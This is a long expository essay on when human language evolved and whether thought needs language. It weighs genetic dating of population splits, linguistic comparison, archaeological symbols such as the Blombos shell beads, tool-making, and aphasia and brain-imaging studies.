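In 2025, researchers led by Qiaomei Fu used ancient proteins and DNA to identify a skull from Harbin in north-eastern China as Denisovan. It is at least 146,000 years old and nearly complete, though it has no lower jaw. The skull shows what a Denisovan face looked like but adds almost nothing to what we know about Denisovan language. The hyoid bone is missing, and *The mystery of language evolution* points out that neither language nor its absence leaves a recognisable imprint on the inside of a skull. The skull may be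 more useful for recognising other Denisovan fossils. If any of those lay beside tools or hearths, researchers could start to study how Denisovans lived.

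## Dating language from population splits and linguistic diversity

Living people offer a way to date language that doesn't depend on bones. Huybregts (2017) and Miyagawa and colleagues use an argument with three premises:

1. All living human populations have the same capacity for language.
2. Populations that share such a capacity inherited it from the population they all descend from.
3. That population first split about 135,000 years ago (Huybregts suggested about 125,000).

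The capacity for language therefore existed by the time the populations split. If it had arisen later, on one side of the split, we would expect to find some people without language or with a very different system, but nobody has found any.

Miyagawa and colleagues call 135,000 years a "lower boundary". This is correct as a minimum age for the capacity for language, but readers could easily mistake it for the time when language began. Miyagawa is clearer in an interview with Arantes (2025), *Human language was already present at least 135,000 years ago*, where he calls it "at least the latest date".

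Language could be much older than 135,000 years. All populations walk upright, so the same argument shows that upright walking is at least 135,000 years old, although it is millions of years old. *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago* (2026) applies the argument to music and gets the same date. Dediu and Levinson could accept 135,000 years as a minimum age for language, although they think it is about half a million years old.

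Miyagawa and colleagues say that their date can't show whether language arose suddenly or gradually. It is evidence only against a late origin. For example, some archaeologists have proposed that a genetic change produced language about 40,000 years ago, when art flourished in Europe. *What is human language, when did it evolve* points out that people had spread from Africa to other parts of the world by about 70,000 years ago, so it is hard to see how a later genetic change could have reached them all. The date would also exclude the more recent half of the period in which Berwick and Chomsky originally placed the origin of Merge.

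### How to date a split

Mutations build up at a fairly steady rate, so two copies of a stretch of DNA differ more the longer ago they had a common ancestor. The expected difference per letter of DNA is

d = 2μT

where μ is the mutation rate per letter per generation and T is the number of generations since that ancestor. The 2 is there because mutations build up on both lines.

*Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* (Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.02 differences per 1,000 DNA letters between ancient southern Africans and other ancient people. At 1.25 mutations per 100 million letters per generation and 29 years per generation, the common ancestors of their DNA lived about 1.2 million years ago on average. The populations split more recently than that, because the ancestral population was already diverse. Two ancient southern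 Africans also differed from each other, by about 0.82 per 1,000 letters. If the ancestral population was equally diverse, only the remaining 0.20 built up after the split, which would then be about 232,000 years old.

Nobody can measure the diversity of the ancestral population directly, so the date depends on an assumed value. Raising that value by about 10%, from 0.82 to 0.90, lowers the estimate by over 90,000 years, to 139,000 years ago.

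Geneticists use more sophisticated methods, but they face the same problem. Many estimate coalescence rates, or how often two copies of a stretch of DNA trace back to a common ancestor in each period. After a clean split, copies from different populations can share only ancestors who lived before the split. Geneticists therefore divide the rate between populations by the rate within them, and often date the split to the time when this ratio is one half.

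Later interbreeding blurs the result. *Tracking human population structure through time from whole genome sequences* (Wang, Mathieson and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by estimating how much interbreeding occurred in each period. The simpler halfway rule can give a date that is badly wrong. In a model from *A weakly structured stem for human origins in Africa* (Ragsdale, Weaver and colleagues, 2023), two African populations separated 60,000 years ago, but the rule dated their split to about 15,000 years ago.

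### Fifteen studies and two newer ones

Miyagawa and colleagues collected 15 estimates, published between 2007 and 2023, of when the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples separated from everyone else. The Khoisan, or Khoe-San, include the San and the Nama.

| Type of DNA | Studies | Median low estimate (years ago) | Median high estimate (years ago) | Midpoint (years ago) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
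| Whole genome | 9 | 108,000 | 162,000 | 135,000 |
| Y chromosome, from fathers | 3 | 120,000 | 156,000 | 138,000 |
| Mitochondrial, from mothers | 3 | 90,000 | 130,000 | 110,000 |
| All | 15 | 110,000 | 156,000 | 133,000 |

The estimated date of the population split is 135,000 years ago, give or take about 20,000 years. This margin is roughly half the gap between the typical high and low estimates, so it isn't a confidence interval. The individual estimates run from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago, and the ranges from two studies fall entirely before 175,000 years ago. Taking a median helps if the studies err in different directions, but not if most of them share a mistaken assumption.

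Newer studies disagree even more about the date of the San split. *A catalogue of early diverged contemporary human genome variation* (2026), based on 150 Khoe-San genomes, puts it at about 115,000 years ago. Jakobsson and colleagues put it between 310,000 and 240,000 years ago. That range includes an earlier estimate of 300,000 years, which Miyagawa and colleagues had dismissed as "clearly implausible".

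Jakobsson and colleagues sequenced DNA from 28 southern Africans who lived between 10,200 and 150 years ago. Those who lived more than 1,400 years ago show no sign of ancestry from elsewhere, which is an important advantage for dating the split. Even the least mixed Khoe-San genomes today have about 21% of their ancestry from other sources, which can make the split look too recent unless the model includes this mixing.

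Ragsdale and colleagues do allow for it, and none of their well-fitting models puts the split earlier than about 140,000 years ago. They argue that older dates come from models that assume the ancestral population was undivided and constant in size. If that population was growing or subdivided, it would have been more diverse than the model assumes, and the split would look too old, as in the calculation above.

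In *Two blind spots in the demographic inference of human origins*, Gutenkunst (2026) explains that such disagreements last because research teams summarise genomes in different ways and rarely test competing kinds of model on the same data. His review dates the San split to between 300,000 and 200,000 years ago, with substantial interbreeding afterwards.

An older split would strengthen the argument about language. If the split happened 300,000 years ago, the capacity for language would be about as old as the oldest known *Homo sapiens* fossils. A split 115,000 years ago would weaken the argument because the capacity could then have arisen 120,000 years ago, a date the evidence doesn't firmly exclude.

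### Could the capacity have spread later?

The second premise is weakened by the fact that populations can exchange genes after they separate. Ragsdale and colleagues estimate that in each generation about 4 in 100,000 gene copies among the ancestors of the Nama came from the ancestors of East Africans. In a population of 10,000, which has 20,000 copies of each gene, that is about 0.8 copies per generation.

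Suppose that a variant needed for language was already common in East Africa and gave its carriers 10% more surviving children. By the formula that de Boer and colleagues used, each copy that reached another population would have about a 9% chance of spreading to everyone there. On average, a copy that would eventually spread would arrive within about 14 generations, then take several hundred more to reach everyone. The whole process might take 15,000 years, so a capacity that arose 100,000 years ago could be universal today.

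This depends on how isolated southern Africa was. Jakobsson and colleagues think detectable gene flow from eastern or western Africa was unlikely before the last 1,400 years, going back to about 200,000 to 150,000 years ago. However, *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* (Padilla-Iglesias, Xue and colleagues, 2026) combined genomes with archaeological sites and past climates, and inferred a corridor between eastern and southern Africa that was open for most of the last 200,000 years. Even if Jakobsson and colleagues are right, a useful variant could have spread through a few migrants who left no detectable trace in the rest of the genome. Jakobsson and colleagues also suggest that people from southern Africa may have carried genes north about 70,000 years ago, so the variant could have spread in that direction too.

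If the genetic basis for language spread after the San split from other populations, it should have left signs of a selective sweep more recent than the split in all populations, including the San. Later analysis did not support the apparent sweep at FOXP2, and so far no gene clearly required for language has shown this pattern. A late spread remains possible, but no positive evidence supports it.

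San genomes, which already counted against one FOXP2 variant, also rule out a variant of the gene TKTL1 as necessary for language. Researchers had linked the TKTL1 variant to the growth of nerve cells in the frontal lobe, and it seemed to be present in 99.97% of modern humans. But Jakobsson and colleagues point out that 32% of the copies of the gene in living Khoe-San people are the older version.

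### More than one ancestral population

The third premise assumes that one population divided in two. In the best-fitting model that Ragsdale and colleagues found, our ancestors instead belonged to at least two "stem" populations, which exchanged genes over hundreds of thousands of years and later merged:

- About 119,000 years ago, part of stem 1 merged with stem 2 in a ratio of 30 to 70, producing the ancestors of the Nama.
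- About 98,000 years ago, another part of stem 1 merged with stem 2 in equal shares, producing the ancestors of the other Africans in the study and of everyone outside Africa.

This history has no single first split, and Ragsdale and colleagues suggest treating 120,000 years ago as the time of the most recent shared ancestry. The argument about language then supports only the weaker conclusion that some of our ancestors had the capacity by about that time, while others alive then might not have. If only stem 2 had the capacity, both groups of descendants could have acquired it in the mergers, and natural selection could have spread it to the rest.

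Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, found signs of an older merger. In their model, two populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged about 300,000 years ago, contributing roughly 80% and 20% of the ancestry of everyone alive. The merger probably came before the San split, so it doesn't undermine the latest date that the split sets for the origin of language. But the genes behind language could have come from two populations that had evolved separately for over a million years. DNA from the smaller contributor is scarce around FOXP2, but it is also scarce around nearly 1,300 other genes, so this is weak evidence about language.

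### Did speech come after the split?

Huybregts thinks people began to speak only after the split. His evidence is the click consonants of southern Africa, which resemble the sound English speakers write as *tut-tut*. He says that all Khoisan groups speak languages with clicks and that nobody else does. From this he infers that the Khoisan groups adopted clicks for speech after separating from other populations.

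Groups other than the Khoisan also use clicks. Pakendorf, Gunnink and colleagues (2017), in *Prehistoric Bantu-Khoisan language contact*, discuss several Bantu languages with clicks, probably copied from Khoisan neighbours. The Hadza of Tanzania also use clicks, and Jakobsson and colleagues report that linguists have rejected the proposed link between the Hadza language and those of southern Africa.

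Even if clicks arose after the split, people could have been talking long before it. Languages often acquire new sounds, and English gained the consonant in the middle of *measure* only in the last few centuries. Miyagawa and colleagues propose that language triggered the routine use of beads and engraved ochre about 100,000 years ago, which doesn't require speech to have begun late.

### Why words lose the trail

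Comparing languages is of limited use for dating the origin of language, because languages keep replacing words and the evidence that they are related eventually runs out. Linguists find that evidence in regular correspondences between sounds, which can connect words that no longer look alike, such as English *two* and Armenian *erku*.

In the 1950s, the linguist Morris Swadesh estimated that a language keeps about 86% of a list of 100 basic words, such as *I* and *water*, for a thousand years. Two languages that separate both lose words, so after t thousand years they still share about

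100 × 0.86^(2t)

of the original words. This gives 22 words after 5,000 years, five after 10,000 and one after 15,000. Unrelated languages also have a few similar words by chance. Persian *bad*, for example, means "bad" but has no historical connection with the English word. After roughly 10,000 years, linguists can no longer reliably tell the real survivors from the coincidences.

Swadesh's constant rate was too simple, because some words last much longer than others. In 2013, the biologist Mark Pagel and colleagues used unusually durable words to argue for a language family about 15,000 years old that covered much of Eurasia. Many linguists rejected this. A date of 15,000 years ago is also only a ninth of the way back to 135,000 years ago.

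Comparing words can't show whether all languages descend from a single one. Huybregts thinks they don't, while Miyagawa told Arantes that today's languages have a common origin. Both views are compatible with an early date for the capacity for language.

### Counting sounds

Other researchers have looked for features of language that change more slowly than words. In 2011, the psychologist Quentin Atkinson studied phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, in 504 languages. Hawaiian has 13, while some Khoisan languages have over 100. Atkinson found that phoneme diversity tends to fall with distance from Africa, and that this distance explained about 19% of the variation between languages.

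Genetic diversity also falls with distance from Africa, because each small group that moved on took only some of the genetic variants with it. Atkinson proposed that small groups lost phonemes in a similar way. If so, people already had spoken languages when they left Africa, 70,000 to 50,000 years ago.

But even a small group of settlers normally brings all the phonemes of its language. Atkinson's explanation therefore works only if small communities lose phonemes over time. However, in a 2012 study of 969 languages, Steven Moran and colleagues found no meaningful link between the number of speakers and the number of phonemes.

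Atkinson's analysis also had statistical problems. It used broad categories, such as small, average and large vowel systems, and gave vowels, consonants and tones equal weight, so a language's use of tones could affect its score as much as its whole set of consonants. Michael Cysouw, Dan Dediu and Steven Moran argued in 2012 that the African origin was an artefact of unsuitable data and a biased method. Nicole Creanza and colleagues found strong evidence against Atkinson's theory in 2015, when they examined 2,082 languages and found that the number of phonemes did not follow the pattern it predicts.

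In 2012, Charles Perreault and Sarah Mathew tried to date the origin of language from phoneme counts. They estimated how fast languages gain phonemes by comparing mainland South-East Asia with the Andaman Islands, where they assumed that small, isolated populations had kept roughly the number their ancestors arrived with. They then calculated how long African languages would have needed to build up their large phoneme inventories. They concluded that language goes back at least to the Middle Stone Age, which lasted from about 300,000 to 30,000 years ago.

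Dates estimated from phoneme counts depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. As a hypothetical example, suppose that languages in one region went from 20 phonemes to 40 in 50,000 years, and that an African language now has 100.

| Phonemes at the start | If languages gain 20 every 50,000 years | If the number doubles every 50,000 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 225,000 years | 166,000 years |
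| 30 | 175,000 years | 87,000 years |

Nobody knows how many phonemes the first languages had or which kind of growth is more realistic. Languages probably don't gain phonemes at a steady rate, either. Xhosa, a Bantu language of South Africa, has at least 15 click consonants. At 20 phonemes per 50,000 years, acquiring them would have taken 37,500 years, but Bantu-speaking farmers reached southern Africa only within about the last 2,000 years.

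## What symbolic artefacts show about language

Archaeologists can date beads and engravings far more directly than linguists can date words or sounds. But a pierced shell doesn't show by itself that its maker could talk. To infer from the shell that its maker used sentences like *Emma saw the pirate*, archaeologists have to show that people wore it, that it stood for something, that they needed language to share its meaning, and that this language had syntax.

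Botha (2016), in *Sea shells, ancient beads and Middle Stone Age symbols*, examines the best-known example of this reasoning. Christopher Henshilwood, Francesco d'Errico and others found shell beads in Blombos Cave, on the South African coast, and inferred that people there had fully syntactic language about 75,000 years ago. Botha requires a "bridge theory" for each step of the inference, meaning a general principle that justifies moving from one claim to the next. According to Kuipers (2022), in *The problem with Symbolic Behaviour*, such a principle must be testable, supported by evidence and not invented just for the case at hand. The principle that thread wears down the edge of a hole meets these conditions easily, because anyone can test it by stringing shells and examining the holes.

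An argument can be weak even if each of its steps is fairly likely. If each of the four steps is 80% likely given the one before, the chance that all four hold is only 41%. The people of Blombos may have had language anyway, but the beads would not show that they did.

### From shell to bead

The first step is the strongest. The cave has yielded 68 pierced shells of a small estuary snail from layers about 73,000 years old. d'Errico, van Niekerk and colleagues (2023), in *New Blombos Cave evidence supports a multistep evolutionary scenario*, describe further shells and give several reasons to think that people pierced and wore them:

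- Snails that die naturally and have holes in the same place are usually etched and fragile. The Blombos shells are well preserved, so people probably collected them alive.
- Experimenters made similar holes by pushing a pointed bone tool through the shell's opening.
- The holes and lips show wear from thread and from other shells, which natural shells lack.
- The snails lived in estuaries 20 to 40 km from the cave.

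Some of the shells have traces of ochre, an iron-rich mineral pigment, and people heated other shells, probably to darken them. The wear suggests that people changed how they strung the beads over time.

This step is less secure at some other sites. The shells from Qafzeh Cave in Israel, about 100,000 years old, have natural holes. *On holes and strings* reports traces of string on five of them, but d'Errico and colleagues cite a study that attributes the notches in the holes to natural wear.

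### From bead to symbol

*Symbolism Without Symbols?* (Kuipers, Zwart and Soressi, 2026) disputes the next step of the argument, using the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of sign. A drawing of a house refers to the house by resembling it, and smoke is a sign of fire because fire causes it. A dove stands for peace only because people have agreed that it does, and Peirce calls only this last kind of sign a symbol.

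Beads can be informative even if people haven't agreed on what they mean. If only one group makes a certain kind of bead, a stranger wearing it probably belongs to that group, just as a regional accent shows where someone grew up. People may also have worn beads because they looked nice, since most jewellery, unlike a wedding ring, isn't a symbol.

Kuipers, Zwart and Soressi add that some animals would pass the usual tests for symbolic behaviour. A chimpanzee called Julie began wearing a blade of grass in her ear, and others in her group copied her and continued after she died. Sperm whale clans identify themselves with arbitrary patterns of sound. Archaeologists who found equally useless and arbitrary local customs among ancient humans might well call them symbolic.

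D'Errico and colleagues cite the choice of a single species, the long distances the shells were carried, the colouring and the resemblance to ornaments in traditional societies as evidence of symbolism. This makes it likely that the beads mattered to their owners, but not that they had an agreed meaning. But Kuipers, Zwart and Soressi go too far in saying that nobody can identify a symbol without knowing what it referred to. Scholars can recognise an undeciphered script as writing because its signs recur in restricted combinations. Similar patterns in beadwork would be evidence of a code, but the Blombos beads are nearly all of one kind.

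### From symbol to syntax

Botha argues that even if the beads were symbols, they give no good reason to infer syntax. Henshilwood and the philosopher Benoît Dubreuil had argued that people who wear ornaments must understand how others see them, and that expressing this requires putting one sentence inside another, as in *Fred sees that I wear the beads*. According to Iliopoulos's *The Evolution of Material Signification* (2016), Botha replied that two simple sentences would be enough: *Fred sees this. I wear the beads.* Everett analyses Pirahã sentences in the same way.

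The Blombos beads are good evidence of a shared custom, but weak evidence of words and almost no evidence of grammar. People may not have needed sentences to convey what the beads stood for. A child could learn this by watching who wore them, and a protolanguage with words for "beads" and "us" would have been enough to explain them to a visitor.

### Were the engravings signs?

*Cross-Modality Information Transfer* reports that Blombos has also yielded over 8,000 pieces of ochre-like material, some engraved with geometric patterns. If these patterns were signs with different meanings, people should have been able to tell them apart.

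Tylén, Fusaroli and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of early symbolic behavior in Homo sapiens*, tested this in five experiments with living people. They used engravings from Blombos and from Diepkloof, another South African site, spanning more than 30,000 years. Later patterns were easier to notice, remember and copy, and looked more like deliberate work in a particular style, but they were no easier to tell apart. Tylén and colleagues conclude that the engravings were probably decorations that people passed down as a tradition. *Neuroimaging supports the representational nature of the earliest human engravings* uses brain imaging to argue that the engravings did represent something. But living viewers are used to pictures and writing, so their brain activity is weak evidence of what the engravers had in mind.

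The engravings on ostrich eggshells, which people used as water flasks, are more elaborate. In *Earliest geometries*, Decembrini, Ottaviano and colleagues (2026) measured 109 fragments from Diepkloof and two other southern African sites. They date the fragments to roughly 65,000 to 60,000 years ago, though researchers disagree about the age of the Diepkloof layers. They found that 83% of the line segments belonged to parallel pairs. In one common design, the engraver drew two long parallel lines and filled the space between them with a row of short ones. Decembrini and colleagues call the rules behind such designs a "geometric grammar" because the engravers repeated elements and embedded some inside others.

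The engravers clearly planned their work, but the comparison with syntax is loose. As with the orangutans' nested sounds, there is no evidence that the nested lines had nested meanings. The engraving custom also disappeared after about 5,000 years and returned only much later. People in southern Africa presumably kept talking in between, so a lack of engravings elsewhere is poor evidence that people there couldn't talk.

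### Older finds and other makers

Several finds are older than the Blombos beads, or come from other human species.

| Find | Approximate age (years) | Proposed makers | Main doubt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engraved shell, Trinil, Java | 540,000–430,000 | *Homo erectus* | A single object of unknown purpose |
| Ochre, Africa | From 500,000; habitual after 160,000 | *Homo sapiens* and earlier humans | Ochre has practical uses too |
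| Wall markings, Rising Star caves, South Africa | 335,000–241,000 | *Homo naledi* | The date comes from remains nearby |
| Pierced shells, Bizmoune Cave, Morocco | 142,000 | *Homo sapiens* | Whether they had an agreed meaning |
| Shells, El Mnasra Cave, Morocco | 115,000–94,000 | *Homo sapiens* | Most have no holes |
| Shells, Cueva de los Aviones, Spain | 115,000 | Neanderthals | The holes are natural |
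| Cave paintings, Spain | At least 64,000 | Neanderthals | The dating method |

*Homo erectus at Trinil on Java used shells for tool production* attributes the engraving to *Homo erectus* but says that nobody can yet assess its function or meaning. The engraving's date may change, because *Revised age and stratigraphy of the classic Homo erectus-bearing succession at Trinil* (Hilgen, Pop and colleagues, 2023) describes the dating of Javanese fossils as a continuing problem.

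*Homo naledi* had a small brain, so the Rising Star markings would be the most surprising find if they are genuine. *An initial report of circa 241,000- to 335,000-year-old rock engravings* (2025) describes crosshatching and other shapes on one pillar, but says only that they "appear to be" engraved. If *Homo naledi* did make them, either a small brain was enough to use symbols or making such marks doesn't require using symbols.

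El Mnasra has the largest collection of shell beads from the African Middle Stone Age. *Aterian shell beads from the coastal site of El Mnasra Cave* (Campmas, Lebon and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 280 shells, of which 154 had pigment or signs of wear. Some of the worn shells had no hole, so people may have attached them to something instead of stringing them. Archaeologists who count only pierced shells could therefore miss some early ornaments.

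*Evolving cultures* mentions eagle talons that Neanderthals may have worn, and lion claws that someone may have kept as decoration about 190,000 years ago. The Spanish paintings are more controversial. In 2018, Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues dated mineral crusts that had formed over red paint in three caves. A new crust contains uranium but hardly any thorium. The uranium slowly decays into thorium, so the ratio of the two gives the crust's age. The oldest crust was more than 20,000 years older than the first good evidence of *Homo sapiens* in Spain. Critics replied that water may have washed out some of the uranium, which would make a crust look too old, and questioned whether all the crusts lay on top of the paint.

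In *Leaping to Language* (2020), Botha rejects the inference from Neanderthal symbols to Neanderthal language for the same reasons he gives in the Blombos case. Anyone who infers language from the Blombos beads should also infer it from similar Neanderthal ornaments, and language would then probably be much older than *Homo sapiens*. Supporters of a late origin can avoid this conclusion only by arguing that the Neanderthal finds are misdated or too rare to count as evidence.

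### Was there an abrupt change?

Around 2000, the archaeologist Richard Klein and the palaeoanthropologist Ian Tattersall thought modern language had appeared between 50,000 and 40,000 years ago, when the archaeological record seemed to change abruptly. The African beads made this date hard to defend. Tattersall has since co-written the essay by Bolhuis and colleagues and the paper by Miyagawa and colleagues, which place the change about 100,000 years ago. Bolhuis and colleagues still describe the origin of language as a single, rapid event, after which people invented art, built cities and reached the moon "within a remarkably short space of time". But cities came more than 90,000 years after the first beads in their account, so language alone can't explain when such changes happened.

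In 2000, Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks argued that the supposed package of modern behaviours had come together in Africa piece by piece, not in a revolution. d'Errico and colleagues now divide the history of body decoration into ten stages. People first used pigment, then collected striking shells, then strung together shells with natural holes. Later they pierced shells deliberately, and at Blombos they eventually added a larger shell of another species. The researchers don't regard the sequence as inevitable, and expect that some groups skipped stages or returned to earlier ones.

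In *The revolution that still isn't*, Scerri and Will (2023) also doubt that all of Africa followed a single path. They test three popular ideas about modern behaviour: that it arrived as a package, that it grew gradually across the continent, and that it reflects a change in the brain. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's interview *Revisiting the Dawn of Human Cognition with Eleanor Scerri Manuel Will* presents their evidence as showing that no cognitive revolution took place.

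The evidence for a scattered record of symbolic behaviour is strong, but it does not show that syntax evolved gradually. People who acquired syntax in a single step could still have taken 100,000 years to develop beads, paint and engravings.

Miyagawa and colleagues try to combine the two views. They propose that language triggered routine symbolic behaviour by speeding up developments already under way, and they point to the gap between their date for the language capacity and the first routine symbols. This is possible, but the gap fits either account of how language arose. Someone who thinks language arose suddenly can say that people first used it only for thought, while a gradualist can say that customs and populations took time to grow. Dediu and Levinson could accept a delay of 400,000 years. The real delay is also unknown, because Miyagawa and colleagues' date of 135,000 years ago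 is only a minimum, and the Bizmoune beads are older.

The trigger hypothesis would be easier to test if it predicted where and when routine symbols should appear. If language alone was enough to produce them, they should have spread through connected populations at about the same time and rarely vanished. The eggshell engravings are evidence against that version of the hypothesis.

### How a gradual change can look sudden

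The number of finds depends on how many groups lived at a given time, how many of them wore beads, and how likely the beads are to survive and be found. If all of these rise slowly, the number of finds rises much faster. The figures in this table are invented, and each input doubles from one period to the next.

| Period | Groups | Share wearing beads | Chance of a find per bead-wearing group | Expected finds | Chance of at least one find |
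| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 10% |
| Middle | 2,000 | 20% | 0.2% | 0.8 | 55% |
| Late | 4,000 | 40% | 0.4% | 6.4 | 99.8% |

Archaeologists would probably find nothing from the early period and several sites from the late one. They might conclude that beads were a late invention, although 100 groups wore them in the early period.

Poor preservation makes this worse, because tattoos, dances and most clothing leave no trace. *Reconsidering the link between past material culture and cognition* quotes Mithen's objection that people who practised such arts would probably have worked bone and stone too. His objection is reasonable for a large population over a long time, but not for every group. The sea has also covered some of the evidence. By the time people abandoned Blombos, the shore was 18 to 30 km away, and any camps they had on the plain between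 the cave and the sea are now underwater.

Archaeologists have searched some regions much more thoroughly than others. Before the discovery at Blombos, they generally believed that ornaments began in Europe no earlier than 40,000 years ago. The finds from that one cave moved the date back by more than 30,000 years, and those from Bizmoune have since moved it back by about another 70,000. With so few sites, the oldest known bead is unlikely to be close in age to the first one made.

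### Do complex tools require syntax?

Stone tools survive much better than beads and are far older, so they could fill some of these gaps. Hafting, or attaching a tool to a handle, is especially interesting because its steps can contain smaller steps, just as a phrase can contain another phrase. To glue a stone point to a spear, the maker has to prepare the point, the shaft and the glue separately before joining them. Making the glue may involve collecting bark, heating it and gathering the tar.

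Bolhuis and colleagues reject the comparison between toolmaking and language, saying that sequences of movements are more like the letters of the alphabet than the words of a sentence. This seems to understate the planning in hafting, where a toolmaker who runs out of tar has to go back to one part of the plan without repeating the rest. However, many animals also pursue goals within goals, and being able to plan actions this way doesn't mean that someone can combine words the same way.

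Some experiments suggest that making and using tools shares resources in the brain with language. In 2013, Natalie Uomini and Georg Meyer measured blood flow in the brains of ten experienced toolmakers, and found similar patterns in each person when they made a handaxe and when they silently thought of words. In 2021, Simon Thibault and colleagues trained people to move small objects with long pliers. Afterwards they were better at understanding sentences like *the writer that the poet admires writes the paper*, while people who had practised with their bare hands did not improve. Using the pliers and understanding the sentences activated overlapping areas deep in the brain.

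The second experiment is better evidence of a link with syntax, because it tested sentences with one clause inside another. But it involved using a tool, not making one, and everyone in both studies had learned to talk long before taking part. According to a review of Botha's book on Neanderthal language by the bookseller NHBS, he objects that such claims start with modern volunteers and assume that toolmaking and speech are alike. Syntax may use brain circuits that evolved for handling tools. If so, ancient toolmakers had some of the circuits syntax requires, which fits a gradual origin well, but they could still have made handaxes for a million years without combining words.

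## Whether language makes open-ended thought possible

Handaxes show that ancient humans could plan, whether or not they could talk. Researchers disagree about how much further thinking can go without language. The strongest view is that it can't go far, because syntax gives human thought its structure. Berwick and Chomsky come close to this view when they describe Merge as a tool of thought. Watumull (2024), in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, likewise argues that language creates thoughts rather than expressing existing ones.

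Other views give language a smaller role. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke and the philosopher Peter Carruthers suggest that the mind has separate systems for things like shape and colour, and that language lets people combine them in a single thought, such as *left of the blue wall*. The philosopher Andy Clark sees words as labels that make abstract ideas easier to hold in mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thinks people have concepts only because they have language. *Language and Thought* (2025) takes the more moderate position that language makes some inferences much easier but isn't necessary for them. On the most modest view, language only conveys thoughts that people could have had without it.

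The claim that thought needs language can also mean different things. It can mean that people need language while they are thinking. It can mean that they need it only to acquire a way of thinking, just as a child may need a teacher to learn long division but can later do it alone. Or it can mean that our ancestors needed language before a way of thinking could evolve, even if people today would develop it without exposure to language. Much of the best-known evidence comes from adults in the middle of a task, so it bears directly only on whether people need language while thinking.

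### Arithmetic after the loss of grammar

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often a stroke. In *Agrammatic but numerate*, Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005) tested three men in their fifties with severe aphasia. The men could not reliably tell *The man killed the lion* from *The lion killed the man*, and none could build a new clause.

Arithmetic has a structure of its own that resembles grammar. The expressions 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 contain the same numbers in different roles. Brackets group numbers as syntax groups words. For example, 36 ÷ (3 × 2) is 6, but someone who ignores the brackets and works from left to right gets 24.

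| Task | S.A. | S.O. | P.R. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matching spoken sentences to pictures (guessing gives 50) | 49 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Subtractions, half with negative answers | 40 of 40 | 35 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Calculations with brackets | 45 of 64 | 52 of 64 | 43 of 64 |
| Bracket errors from working left to right | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The men also had to write a number between 1 and 2, then a bigger one still below 2, and so on. On a similar problem S.O., a former university professor with advanced knowledge of mathematics, wrote 2.9, 2.99, 2.995, 2.997, 2.999, 2.9999 and 2.99999. He could no longer produce a phrase, but he could still extend a series without any fixed limit. He and S.A. also made many mistakes with number words but none with digits, so they were probably not calculating in words.

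This is strong evidence that adults can handle nested structure without being able to use the grammar of their language. It is weaker evidence that they can do so without words, because all three men could still match at least 60 of 66 spoken words to the right picture.

People with aphasia who have lost more of their vocabulary tend to do worse on reasoning tests. In *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (2015), Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues asked patients to work out the rule for sorting a set of cards. About 70% of the patients completed at least two of the test's six categories, but nobody with a severe loss of comprehension did. Many patients with poor grammar and better comprehension did well.

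Damage that destroys comprehension may also impair reasoning only because it spreads to nearby areas that people use for reasoning. This explanation is reasonable, and a single patient who reasons well without language is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the men whom Varley and colleagues tested had not lost most word meanings, so their cases do not rule out a role for words.

### Beliefs and logic

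Researchers have also tested whether people with aphasia understand that others can be mistaken. In a typical false-belief task, Emma puts her binoculars in a chest and leaves, and a pirate moves them to a barrel. Someone who understands false beliefs expects Emma to look in the chest. Some psychologists think children learn to understand false beliefs through sentences that put one clause inside another, such as *Emma thinks that the binoculars are in the chest*.

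*Intact first- and second-order false belief reasoning in a patient* (Apperly, Samson and colleagues, 2006) describes PH, a patient with severe grammatical impairments who had trouble with sentences containing embedded clauses, among others. PH nevertheless answered almost perfectly on false-belief tests, which two other patients with severe grammatical impairments had already passed. PH also passed a non-verbal test about what one person thinks another person believes. But PH could still judge how much certainty different words for mental states imply, so knowing the meanings of such words might matter for reasoning about beliefs.

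Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, tested two people with severe aphasia, S.A. and G.S., on logic. In one task, the two participants saw a list of numbers turn into another list, such as 5, 7 into 7, 5, 7, and had to find the rule. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40, about as well as healthy people. They also had to complete patterns of shapes, and scored 2.3 and 1.8 standard deviations above the average for their ages.

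S.A. seems to be the same man Varley and colleagues tested two decades earlier, since the initials, age and cause of brain damage all match. So the two studies probably involve four patients, not five. Some of them were unusually able. That doesn't weaken the conclusion that a person can reason without grammar, but less able people might depend on language more.

### Language areas in the scanner

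In *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024) combine the evidence from aphasia with brain scans of healthy people. They focus on a network of areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, that responds more strongly to sentences than to lists of words, and more strongly to words than to made-up words. It responds whether people are listening, reading or speaking. Fedorenko and colleagues report that it responds little when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about other people's beliefs.

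Kean and colleagues checked this with easy and hard arguments that began with a sentence like "If the block is large, then it is not yellow." An easy argument continued "The block is large, so it is not yellow," and a hard one "The block is yellow, so it is not large." The language network responded to both, because people were reading sentences, but it responded no more strongly to the hard ones. It did respond slightly more when people had to find a rule for the number lists than when they applied a known rule, but this difference was less than a quarter as large as the difference between reading sentences and reading made-up words.

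This comparison would miss any contribution that language makes equally to easy and hard arguments. The patients can't show whether there is one, because they couldn't read the arguments. Their success with number rules and patterns makes such a contribution less likely, but there is less evidence on this kind of deduction than on arithmetic.

Hino, Umejima and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought*. They scanned 18 people who had used Japanese Sign Language since birth. Language areas were more active when the participants chose the missing scene in a picture story than when they chose the missing piece of a picture. But a story also has characters, events and causes, so the two puzzles differ in more than the linguistic structure that Hino and colleagues point to.

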